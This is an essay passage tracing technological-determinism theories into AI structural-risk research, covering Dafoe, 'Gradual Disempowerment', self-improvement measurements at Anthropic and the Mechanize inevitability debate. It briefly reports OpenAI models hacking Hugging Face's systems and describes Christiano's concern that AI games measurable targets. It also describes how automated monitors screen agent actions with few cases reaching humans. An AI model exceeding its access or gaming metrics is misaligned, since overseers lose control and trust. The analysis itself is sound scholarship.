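The clearest link between the older debate and AI risk research is the political scientist Allan Dafoe. The careers organization 80,000 Hours introduced him on its podcast as a former academic who had studied technological determinism and great-power conflict. He then became the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, and later joined Google DeepMind.

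Dafoe published *On Technological Determinism* in 2015, in the journal that had printed Winner's attack on the constructivists in 1993. He wanted to turn "determinist" from a critic's label into a useful name for a family of claims that put more emphasis than usual on technology's tendencies to develop autonomously and to shape society. These two tendencies correspond to the two theses that MacKenzie had separated, but Dafoe made each a matter of degree. He also thought that some of the dispute arose because people defined technology differently. For example, someone who counts only machines as technology will see an army's new drill manual as a social cause, while Ellul would have called the manual a technique.

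Dafoe argued that constructivists and determinists can both be right, depending mainly on the scale they study. A historian who studies the British Admiralty in 1904 will find admirals quarrelling over the size of guns, and may conclude that the winners' connections decided the matter. If the historian instead compares the navies of the great powers in 1850 and 1914, he will find that all of them replaced wooden sailing ships with steel steamships, and that no admiral could have kept his country a great naval power under sail.

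Determinists still had to explain why choices that look free up close form a pattern. Dafoe's answer was military-economic adaptationism, the claim that military and economic competition selects the technologies and societies that survive. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the idea by saying that everyone may be free for a while to make uncompetitive choices, but competition constrains the outcome on a large scale. Veblen and Heilbroner had described such pressure among firms, and Dafoe added the pressure of war. His theory also avoids a difficulty in Kelly's, because states and firms, unlike the technium, have rivals.

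Dafoe treated this mechanism as one case of a broader theory, sociotechnical selectionism, which also covers the constructivists' cases. Cyclists who choose a safer bicycle, for example, also select among designs, but through their own tastes rather than through war or bankruptcy. The broader theory fits so many outcomes that it would be hard to refute. Military-economic adaptationism is more useful because it would be easier to prove wrong.

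### Five states and one technology

A small calculation shows how the mechanism can work without coercion. Suppose five states each start with 100 units of resources and hold public hearings before large decisions. Their resources grow by 20 per cent each round. A new planning system would raise a state's growth to 50 per cent, but it works only if the state gives up the hearings. One state adopts the system, and the other four keep their hearings because they prefer them.

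| Round | Adopter's resources | Resources of each other state | Share of all resources in states with hearings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 80% |
| 1 | 150 | 120 | 76% |
| 5 | 759 | 249 | 57% |
| 10 | 5,767 | 619 | 30% |

The ratio of the adopter's resources to everyone else's starts at 1 to 4 and grows by a factor of 1.5/1.2, or 1.25, each round. The adopter has more than half of the total by the seventh round. After ten rounds, the other four governments still hold hearings, and each is six times richer than at the start. But hearings precede decisions about only 30 per cent of the world's resources.

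Some of the four will probably not wait that long. If two of them become frightened and adopt the system after the fifth round, the share falls to about 11 per cent by the tenth. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe said that a group that gains an advantage eventually puts pressure on the rest, which either adopt its methods or lose their resources to it.

Japan is a good historical case. Its rulers could keep most foreigners out for over two centuries without losing territory because no strong rival was pressing them. American warships arrived in 1853 and forced the country to open its ports. Within fifteen years a new government had taken power, and it began to build railways and a conscript army.

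The calculation assumes that a smaller share harms a state. This is true if richer rivals can invade it or outbid it for oil and food, but Costa Rica has had no army since 1948 and still exists, partly because it has treaties and powerful allies. The calculation also needs growth rates, so a researcher has to be able to measure the advantage before the contest is over, as with Hughes's momentum. And the four states could agree on a tariff against the adopter, which might eliminate its advantage.

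### From competition to structural risk

Dafoe's August 2018 research agenda for AI governance made the political dynamics among firms, governments and publics one of its three areas of study. Six months later, he and Remco Zwetsloot introduced the idea of structural risk in an article that *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* credits as the source.

In the example of the five states, if any of the other four would have adopted the planning system in the first state's place, persuading the first state to refuse would only have changed which state adopted it first. Zwetsloot and Dafoe make the same point with an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

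They ask two questions about AI. The first is how it changes the situations in which people make decisions. Nuclear deterrence, for example, depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to find submarines from sensor data, a government that only wanted to defend itself might be tempted to fire first in a crisis. Nobody would have misused the AI, and it might play no part in the fighting. They compare this to the European railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables pushed governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. Historians still dispute how much the timetables contributed to the war.

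The other question is how existing pressures affect the way people build and use AI. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a woman in Arizona. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, drawing on later investigations, write that the car had detected her in time to brake, but engineers had switched off its emergency braking because they feared sudden stops would make it look worse than competitors' cars. The engineers also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was thinking of closing their unit. However, the safety driver had been watching a television programme on her phone, so a prosecutor could reasonably attribute the death to her negligence. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* similarly argues that structural risks overlap with accidents and misuse, and that a separate category for cases where structure matters most would have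 unclear boundaries.

Structural risk is broader than the 2015 mechanism of selection among states. Selection takes decades, whereas a nuclear crisis may be over in a day without changing any state's share of anything. Dafoe (2019) listed eight structural sources of risk in slides for a talk, and only one was competitive incentives. Another, unclear responsibility, recalls Winner on complexity, and a third, achievements that people can't reverse, recalls Ellul on irreversibility. The slides offer no evidence that Dafoe took either idea from these writers.

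*AI Governance* (Dafoe 2022) returned to the longer view under the name "value erosion". It argues that whenever people have to trade something they value, such as safety, privacy or equality, against performance in a high-stakes contest, competition pushes them to give it up. Dafoe's examples include a note for Mark Zuckerberg's testimony to Congress, in which his staff wrote that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The example also shows that a firm can cite competition because it doesn't want regulation, so claims of competitive pressure need checking.

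### Who cites whom

*Gradual Disempowerment* is the fullest statement so far of the hypothesis that people could gradually lose influence as AI replaces their participation. Its survey of related work in economics, history and sociology begins with Dafoe's 2015 paper. It then covers a 2024 article Dafoe co-wrote on competition among states, which holds that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

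The reference list of the January 2025 version of "Gradual Disempowerment" does not include Ellul, Mumford, Winner, Wiener, Weizenbaum, Marcuse, Galbraith, Hughes or Joy, or even the 2019 article on structural risk. The paper does cite Marshall McLuhan and Elizabeth Eisenstein on printing, so Kulveit and colleagues had not ignored the history of technology. It also cites Russell's *Human Compatible*, which connects it indirectly to Wiener.

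Much of their argument comes from other sources. They quote a 2002 paper in which Bostrom warned that evolutionary development might erode humanity's core values, and they draw on economists who study automation and political scientists who study states that live on oil revenue. In his 2022 chapter, Dafoe likewise credits the idea of value erosion to Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, and he cites neither Ellul nor his own 2015 paper.

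People often absorb ideas from books they don't cite, so a reference list can't prove that nobody had read Ellul. Still, the few documented links between the older theories and this paper run mostly through Dafoe. If its writers did reach similar conclusions largely on their own, that agreement counts slightly in favour of the conclusions. It would count for more if the two groups had been observing different kinds of society, rather than the same kind of industrial one.

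## What the theories anticipated about structural AI risk, and what they missed

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over society even if AI improves slowly and no AI system ever tries to seize power. Their argument has six steps, some of which the older theorists had already proposed.

"Gradual Disempowerment" starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee, for example, because farmers, shippers and baristas all earn a living by supplying it. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that these systems are fairly well aligned with what people want, not that they are just.

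People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. But the systems also depend on people, and Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than deliberate steering, though it is hard to notice because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Firms need workers, who have received about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gave many of them a reason to build schools and extend political rights, and even a dictator needs police who will obey him.

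If AI takes over this work, both kinds of influence weaken. Strikers lose leverage once their employer can manage without them, and a government funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Some systems already reward harmful behaviour, and AI may be better than people at earning those rewards.

The fifth step is that trouble in one system spreads to the others. A company that grows rich by replacing its staff can spend the money on lobbying, as tobacco companies did with their profits. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If the government supports everyone who has lost a job, people come to depend on a government that no longer depends on them. The conclusion is that people might lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and in the worst case to feed themselves.

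Most of this depends on the claim that governments and firms treat people well because they need them. The best evidence comes from states that live on oil revenue. Their governments need taxes less and tend to be less responsive to citizens. Norway has remained democratic despite its oil, but it was a democracy before it found any, and most Norwegians still work and pay taxes. Its institutions have not been tested in an economy where employers need almost nobody.

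Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer while making a shrinking share of economic decisions, from absolute disempowerment, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy. Rising incomes would not rule out either, because in a simplified model in the paper, wages rise during early automation and then collapse before machines can do every task. They therefore propose measuring influence directly, for example by the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

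### Five claims compared

The AI researcher Paul Christiano had described a similar gradual loss of control in his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*. The table compares these two works' claims with older ones.

| Older claim | Similar claim about AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ellul and Winner: people can lose control of society without anyone seizing it | Kulveit and colleagues: managers, officials and consumers hand work to AI for ordinary reasons | The newer account explains more fully what each of them gains |
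| Winner: people adjust their ends to the available means | Christiano: AI will serve goals that people can measure better than goals they can't | People may keep their original goals and still not achieve them |
| Galbraith: firms shape the wants they serve | Kulveit and colleagues: AI systems will influence what people buy, enjoy and believe | Firms may eventually not need human customers |
| Mumford: people accept control in return for comfort | Kulveit and colleagues: people may live well while losing their say | The system may no longer need anything in return |
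| Winner: nobody understands a complex system well enough to answer for it | Kulveit and colleagues: AI will work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee | Machines do much of the checking too |

The theories came closest to anticipating structural AI risk when they described how people can lose control without anyone intending it. The Skolt herders in Winner's example bought snowmobiles to round up reindeer faster, and none of them wanted to ruin their neighbours. Kulveit and colleagues give similar examples from the present. AI companies resist some regulation to protect their profits, governments compete over AI research, and some people try to reduce the stigma against having an AI partner, but none of them is trying to reduce humanity's influence.

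Winner's idea of reverse adaptation is similar to Christiano's worry, but not identical. In Winner's example, schools taught less writing because computers could not mark essays, so people came to value what the machine could measure. Christiano worries that AI will make people much better at achieving measurable goals while everything else suffers. Suppose a city uses an AI system to reduce reported burglaries. The system might help the police catch burglars, or it might make the reporting form so long that victims give up. In the second case, residents still want safe homes and may wrongly believe they have them. AI could also remove the reason schools taught less writing in Winner's example, because a language model can mark essays, but pupils would then have a reason to learn whatever style the model scores highly.

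Galbraith claimed that large firms could manage their customers' wants, which Ford failed to do with the Edsel. AI might give firms more of this control. Websites already test different versions of a page on their visitors, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to find people's psychological weaknesses more efficiently than these tests do. AI companions can also offer more patience and affection than many people get from one another. Galbraith's theory might describe an AI company better than it described Ford. But he assumed that customers would have wages to spend. If they don't, firms have little reason to manage their wants and can sell to other AI-run firms instead.

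*When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) gives the fullest AI version of Mumford's bribe. Krook imagines an AI that acts in everyone's best interests. It makes better decisions than people do, so they let it choose their jobs, partners and dinners, and they gradually lose the skill of deciding. Krook compares this to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who can't make them well. He thinks no reward can make up for the loss of autonomy, and cites the slave owners who defended slavery by claiming that enslaved people were happy.

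The comparison with slavery is weak, because slave owners lied about how happy slaves were and used force, whereas the people Krook imagines really are well looked after and could refuse. Conservatorship is a better comparison, but a court imposes it, whereas someone who takes good advice can still reject it next time. Krook's point about skill is more convincing, because a person who has not made a serious decision for twenty years may have the right to refuse advice but not know how to manage without it.

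The system Mumford feared gave people housing and medical care in return for their work and compliance. An AI version that needed neither would be worse, because the housing and care would then be gifts that the provider could stop giving.

Figures on Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude, illustrate Winner's point about complexity. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that about 30,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any given time in August 2026. An automatic monitor checks each action before it happens. The system also flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a person. This may be enough if the monitors pick the right 50, but people can find out only by also reading some of the transcripts that the monitors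 did not pick.

### Self-augmentation in AI research

Ellul claimed that technique grows by itself and that people are only an incidental cause of its growth. Heystee applies this to AI, arguing that image recognition and language processing arose because earlier techniques had produced more data than people could handle. AI that develops better AI would be a much clearer example, and researchers have begun to measure the extent to which AI already does this.

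In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. As Raj explains, "leads" means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude either leads or does large parts under close direction. It does not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

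IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic produced these figures. Staff sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records of July 2026 and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels. Claude then studied how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated each one was, so Anthropic's model was rating its own contribution. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast AI improves, so a laboratory could automate much of its routine work without making discoveries any sooner.

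Outsiders can't easily measure the speed of AI development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public tests of AI models can't show how much those models speed up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. Anthropic gave such evidence to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The resulting report, published in November, found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

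Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's model development has sped up 1.9 times since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3. It attributed about 80 per cent of the improvement to the use of AI in research, but was very unsure of that share. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which might exaggerate the gain, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

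Even a doubling doesn't show that AI progress can sustain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue without growth in outside inputs such as researchers and training computers. Its basic model has two feedback loops. Better algorithms affect how easily people find the next improvement, and they also make AI more capable, so that it can help more with the research.

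Suppose algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient. Let *s* be the percentage change this directly causes in the rate of further improvements, and let *c* be the percentage rise in AI capabilities. Let *r* be the percentage change in the rate of improvements for each 1 per cent rise in capabilities. Progress accelerates by itself if

*s* + *c* × *r* > 1.

With invented values of 0.3 for *s*, 0.5 for *c* and 0.8 for *r*, the total is 0.7. Algorithms still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year unless people add researchers or computers. If AI becomes twice as helpful in research, *r* rises to 1.6 and the total to 1.1, so the annual percentage improvement grows even if people add neither. A total of exactly 1 gives the constant rate of growth that Ellul's law of geometric progression describes. In industries from farming to semiconductors, *s* alone is well below 1, so those industries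 have needed ever more research to keep growing steadily.

Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimated that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-unit rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a common scale for comparing AI models, made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They put the actual figure at about 9 per cent since companies introduced coding agents, and think it has been rising. METR's later finding doesn't settle whether progress can sustain its own acceleration, because METR measured progress at a company that was still adding computers.

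The speed of AI progress is also a poor guide to whether that progress is accelerating further progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this feedback with a number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease, that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Improvements compound if the number is above 1. An AI company could pass 1 before anyone noticed an acceleration, and it could also progress quickly for other reasons without reaching 1.

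For now, people remain more than an incidental cause. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that AI agents at Anthropic began to work more total hours than its employees in March 2026, but spent around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person's instructions, feedback or approval. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* adds that human review of code had become the slowest step. Diario Popular reports that some employees estimated in informal Slack polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, while the company's overall pace had not quite doubled. The time agents spend waiting for people may explain part of the gap, though the employees may also have overestimated their speed.

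Ellul was therefore right that each advance can make the next one easier, but wrong to treat the human part as negligible. People still choose the research, check it and pay for the computers. He would have expected engineers to treat waiting for human approval as one more technical problem, and he may yet prove right, because a company that could safely remove the wait would gain an advantage over its rivals.

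### What the theories missed

Most of the older writers assumed that the technical system would always need people. Ellul described how schools and advertisers fit people to the system, which would be unnecessary if it could run without them. Galbraith thought specialists had gained power because large firms could not replace their knowledge. Haff made the assumption explicit in his rule that the technosphere must provide for most people because it depends on their work.

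With AI, that rule could stop holding. Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines either made workers more efficient or took over narrow tasks, so people moved to other work. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody still has to know which sum to do. An AI system that can also decide which sum to do leaves people less other work to move to. Employers who expect this may stop training people before it happens. Business Today reports that junior technical hiring at Anthropic fell from 27 per cent to 9 per cent. A single AI company is hardly typical, but firms that hire few beginners now will have few experienced people later, and will then need AI more.

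Some writers anticipated this. Butler wrote that the machines' kindness would depend on their need for people, Wiener warned Reuther about workers whom manufacturers could easily replace, and Mumford expected automation to remove the megamachine's disobedient human parts. But Mumford mainly feared that the machine would control everyone, and he said less about what would happen to people it didn't need.

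The theories also barely address technical systems that pursue goals. Ellul's technique has no goal, and Winner's snowmobiles changed the Skolts' lives without being given a task. An AI agent with a task can take steps that nobody suggested. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, mentions that OpenAI found its models had hacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Wiener had foreseen this kind of problem in 1960, but the theorists who wrote about whole societies did not pursue it.

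In Kulveit and colleagues' argument, goal-directed systems matter even if they never disobey. An official can apply a harsh rule leniently, and a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI systems replace them and follow orders more reliably, a government loses that check on its worst decisions. Winner's account of large organizations relies on people who go along with the system but could stop doing so.

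Most of the theories also understated the role of competition. Ellul held that economic change follows from technique, Heidegger offered no causal explanation, and Mumford attributed the arms race partly to a compulsion to extend control. Galbraith thought the largest firms had mostly escaped competition. Veblen, Marcuse and Heilbroner are partial exceptions, since they described how one firm's advantage forces others to follow.

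Competition is a major part of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, as it is in Dafoe's account of selection among states. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human supervision to lose business to firms that don't, and governments to face the same pressure from other governments. This fills a gap in Ellul's theory, in which technicians adopt the most efficient method as if it were a matter of arithmetic. A firm without competitors could keep a slower method for as long as its owners liked it, but competition may force a firm to give it up even if everyone who works there would rather keep it.

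### Was control lost long ago?

Heystee thinks AI researchers are warning about a loss of control that has already happened. Drawing on Ellul, he argues that Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and reports by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, make three errors. First, they look for one identifiable machine that might go rogue, which is why Bostrom discusses physically confining it. But technique, as Ellul describes it, is spread through the whole of society, and nobody can switch it off. Second, they assume that people can still steer AI towards its benefits and away from its dangers. Third, they place the loss of control in the future. Heystee accepts that a rogue AI might be a real danger, but he worries that warnings about it convince people that they are in control now.

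Ellul's objection to looking for one machine does not apply to Kulveit and colleagues, who agree that the danger lies in how a whole society works. They disagree with him about when control is lost. Heystee defines "out of control" as behaving in a way that is counter to human interests or purposes, with no obvious prospect of bringing it back under them. In the early 1950s, shortly before Ellul published his book in 1954, life expectancy at birth was about 46 years worldwide, and more than one child in five died before the age of five. Life expectancy is now about 73, and fewer than one child in 25 dies that young. These gains are hard to reconcile with the view that technique has been working against human interests for seventy years.

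Heystee could reply that technical society teaches people to want what it can supply, as Marcuse argued about false needs. That might explain the demand for a faster car, but long before vaccines existed, parents wanted their children to survive. He would do better to drop the word "interests" and say only that nobody chose the direction of society. People can be lucky and live longer in a society whose direction they didn't choose.

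Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people did well even where they had little control because employers wanted healthy workers and governments wanted educated soldiers. On this view, Ellul was partly right about the past, but the danger is still new because AI may remove this need for people, which had protected them. A long record of rising welfare would then be weak evidence about the future.

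But need can't be the whole explanation. An American aged 65 could expect to live about 14 more years in 1950 and can now expect between 19 and 20, although few employers depend on people that old. Pensioners vote, have savings, and have children who care about them. Governments also eradicated smallpox through a campaign they planned and paid for together, which is hard to describe as technique running by itself. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among taxpayers, nurses and police officers who expect to grow old themselves. That is true, and nobody knows how well pensioners would do in a country where machines had replaced those people. Still, their case suggests that votes and affection give people some protection even when their work isn't needed.

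### Resistance and the charge of determinism

Heystee thinks Bostrom and the Center for AI Safety are too hopeful about control, while Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks Kulveit and colleagues are too pessimistic and accuses them of technological determinism. He examines their paper alongside a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He objects that the many feedback loops in both accounts all make the danger worse, and that both leave out the people who would notice what was happening and fight it.

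Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which English farm workers broke threshing machines. His recent ones include hunger strikes against AI development and the 2023 strike by American screenwriters, who demanded limits on the use of AI. He notes that AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than earlier victims of machinery. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to follow different paths because their laws and institutions differ, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe the eventual loss of influence as global.

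Jedlička's most original idea is the "social singularity", a point at which people's expectations of advanced AI change society enough to redirect AI itself. MacKenzie showed that a forecast of more accurate missiles could come true because people acted on it. Jedlička describes the opposite effect, in which a forecast of human disempowerment might frighten enough people into preventing it.

The charge of determinism is only partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues describe what will happen "by default", and they propose ways to strengthen human control, which would be pointless if the outcome were inevitable. They also consider whether people would notice and coordinate. But they spend much more time on why resistance might fail than on when it might succeed, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Jedlička is right that this leaves a gap, because a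 union that wins a contract limiting AI is as much a part of the system as the employer.

But his examples also support the other side. The screenwriters won limits on AI after striking for nearly five months, largely because the studios could not yet make films and series without writers. The Luddites had much less success, and the British government sent thousands of soldiers against them. If resistance works best when employers need the people who resist, it will be weaker after AI has replaced those people. Legislators can still limit AI, but AI companies can lobby them, as tobacco companies did.

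Jedlička concedes several points. He warns against survivorship bias, meaning that people may trust society to correct itself only because they live in one of the societies that did. He accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. He also allows that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted it. The remaining disagreement is mostly about timing. Researchers could study it by recording the limits that unions and legislatures win on AI, and how many of those limits are still in force once employers no longer need the workers who demanded them.

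## The dispute over whether the course of AI can be chosen

Jedlička's hope that frightened people might redirect AI depends on AI having more than one possible course. Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the entire economy, argues that it has only one. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. They argue that barriers can only delay the stream's arrival at the valley floor.

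Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there. Engineers have less reason to turn the company down if they believe that somebody will automate all work anyway, so the argument should be checked carefully, though it could still be right. Luke Drago, who has answered it at length, also has a commercial interest, because his company, Workshop Labs, is developing AI that works on behalf of individuals.

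### The order of invention

Barnett and colleagues first argue that people discover technologies in an order they don't choose, because each invention requires earlier ones. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. They also argue that invention follows quickly once its requirements are in place. From the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia, they estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

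Examples like Hall and Héroult share a weakness with Ogburn and Thomas's list, which left out inventions that only one person made. Clancy adds that inventors can combine existing technologies in a vast number of ways and have explored them haphazardly, though he allows that this may matter little if only a few combinations are useful. In the GPT-4 example, the model came soon after the computing power became available partly because people had already decided to pay for it. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, points out that Google chose to publish the design behind today's language models, and that donors who expected no return funded OpenAI as a non-profit. He thinks such choices brought advanced AI forward by decades, though that figure is a guess.

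Barnett and colleagues also cite the Aztecs and the Spanish, who both had irrigation, currency, tax officials and monumental stone buildings after more than 10,000 years apart. They list the wheel among the inventions that civilizations made independently. Drago replies that the Aztecs put wheels only on toys, although people could have pushed carts without draft animals. The Incas had llamas but used them only as pack animals. Inca roads had long flights of steps, so a llama cart might have been little use there, but a wheelbarrow would surely have helped a mason in the Aztec capital.

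Readers may reasonably ask whether a society without steel can show anything about AI. Matthijs Maas, who writes as criticalmaas, examines five ways of deciding which societies count as technological civilizations and rejects them all. Defining a civilization as a society with monuments, roads and an army makes it circular to say that civilizations converge on those things. Judging by lasting art favours people who built in stone over the Kushans, whose enormous wooden towers near modern Peshawar burned down after lightning strikes. Judging by how well a society treated its people would exclude many empires, and judging by survival would exclude Bronze Age states that fell to rivals with simpler technology.

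Maas thinks most people really have a fifth test in mind, whether a society helped to bring about the industrial revolution. But historians disagree about whether that revolution needed cheap coal, the printing press or a culture of improvement, so they can't agree on which earlier technologies led to it. Maas would instead include every society's record and weigh each case afterwards.

That seems right, and Barnett and colleagues used the Aztecs as evidence themselves. But the evidence may still favour their view on balance. Heilbroner thought technical change was less predictable before capitalism, when markets put less pressure on people to adopt cheaper methods. The Aztecs' lack of wheelbarrows shows that people can ignore a useful invention when none of their rivals is using it, but AI companies have rivals that do use such inventions.

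### Cloning and nuclear power

Barnett and colleagues also claim that people can't control which technologies they end up with. They accept that governments have restricted nuclear power and human cloning, but point out that nuclear power had substitutes such as coal and gas, and that a cloned child would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They argue that efforts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within five years. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* finds that new media, from printing to smartphones, also spread despite the alarm they caused.

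Drago notes that this claim is narrower than the one about the order of invention, since it covers only technologies that give a decisive advantage. He calls the claim unfalsifiable because a defender can always say that a technology people gave up must not have given a decisive advantage. The objection holds if people judge the advantage afterwards, but they could instead estimate it beforehand from the money or military strength the technology is likely to bring within, say, ten years.

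Nuclear power in the United States looks like a case of delay. Utilities cancelled more than a hundred planned reactors and ordered no new ones for about thirty years after 1978. Public opposition grew after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, but high costs and slow growth in demand had already stopped most orders, so this was only partly a decision to restrain the technology. Meanwhile, France came to rely on reactors for most of its electricity. Two new reactors opened in Georgia in 2023 and 2024, and in 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power from a reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner plans to restart. But the delay had lasting effects, because American utilities burned coal and gas instead, and much of the carbon dioxide is still in the air.

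Human cloning looks more like a case of prevention. Scottish scientists announced the cloned sheep Dolly in 1997, and many countries then banned the cloning of people. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, so a human clone is probably possible, but no case has been confirmed. Law can't be the whole explanation, because the United States has no federal ban. Early attempts would probably cause miscarriages and produce sick children, and most infertile couples have safer options. A government that cloned a brilliant physicist would also have to wait about 25 years for the clone to reach graduate school.

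Barnett and colleagues are therefore right that cloning shows little about a technology that becomes profitable within months. But they dismiss the example partly because only one human generation has passed since cloning became feasible. If they can always ask for another generation, no period of restraint can count as evidence against their view.

They propose nuclear weapons as a truer test, but the record is more mixed than they suggest. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began, and says that states abandoned most of them. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Some of the others gave up because an ally had promised to defend them, which is a kind of substitute for having the weapons themselves. Decisions to give up these programmes greatly limited how many governments have nuclear weapons,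 though they did not prevent the weapons from existing.

Maas thinks people underestimate restraint because weapons that nobody built get little attention, and because observers tend to assume that a project a government abandoned would never have worked. The United States, for example, never built the ten-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller wanted, and the Soviet Union cancelled an early version of the internet. But he concedes that restraint is harder with AI. It was easier where one institution controlled a project, where the public disliked it, or where it took many years to produce anything profitable, whereas AI companies can sell each model while they develop the next.

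Drago's best example is solar and wind power, which governments sped up with subsidies when they cost far more than coal. Manufacturers learned to make the equipment more cheaply, and solar and wind can now compete without much help. He says renewables produce close to half of all electricity, but the share in 2024 was about a third. The subsidies changed which technology was cheapest. But the world burned a record amount of coal in 2024, so it seems easier to speed up a new technology than to get rid of a profitable one.

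### Tools and replacements

Drago wants to do for AI what the subsidies did for solar power, by developing systems that help people work before other companies develop systems that replace them. Barnett and colleagues say this approach can't last. A vacuum cleaner lets a person clean faster, but that person still has to be in the room, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there.

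Suppose a cleaner earns $20 an hour and cleans two rooms an hour, so each room costs $10. A tool that costs $1 a room and doubles her speed lowers the total to $6. To replace her, a robot now has to cost less than $6 a room, not $10. Better tools lower that threshold further, but never below the cost of the little time she still spends on each room. If robots keep getting cheaper, they will eventually replace her unless customers prefer a person or the law requires one.

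That supports Barnett and colleagues about the long run, provided that robots can do the whole job. But how long that takes matters to the cleaner. Drago argues that companies selling tools to individuals will have more customers and so will learn faster than companies selling automation to large firms. He admits that this is speculative, and that the market for such tools would shrink if many people lost their wages first.

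Finally, the essay claims that full automation is desirable because it would bring great wealth and medical cures. Drago answers by quoting Barnett, who had guessed earlier in 2025 that wages had about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Mechanize has said that people could live on investments, government support and charity, and that rich countries already redistribute a great deal. They do, but among citizens whose work and taxes they need, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear.

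Even if full automation were inevitable and good, it wouldn't follow that people should hurry it. The essay concedes that people can delay a technology, and a legislature could use a ten-year delay to settle who will own the robots. The best reply is that patients would die during those ten years for lack of a cure. *Water Above the Ocean* shares this concern and favours getting life-saving technology such as self-driving cars to everyone quickly. But it also holds that how people get there matters, and that AI will turn out better under the control of liberal democracies with fair elections.

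### Forecasts as theories of history

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disputes like this one are mostly about history and philosophy rather than engineering. They divide the participants into transformationalists, who expect AI to remake society, and sceptics, who don't. Each side has strong and weak versions. Strong transformationalists think the change is certain, and weak ones think it probable. Strong sceptics doubt that anyone can usefully forecast technology so far ahead.

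Fisher and Severini trace the dispute to three questions: whether a machine can be intelligent and how anyone would know, how much history to use as a guide to the future, and whether invention will speed up, continue steadily or slow down. The answer to the third depends on whether new ideas arrive faster than new obstacles. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that research productivity halves about every 13 years. At that rate, steady progress requires an eightfold increase in research effort over 39 years. AI might supply the extra effort, which is why the feedback that Cunningham and colleagues modelled matters.

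Long-range forecasts have a poor record on both sides. In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth of coal output, predicted that the pace of progress would become practically infinite by 2025. In 2005 the sceptic Theodore Modis fitted a levelling-off curve to internet use and expected growth to stop at about 72 per cent of people. Use in the United States is now around 92 per cent.

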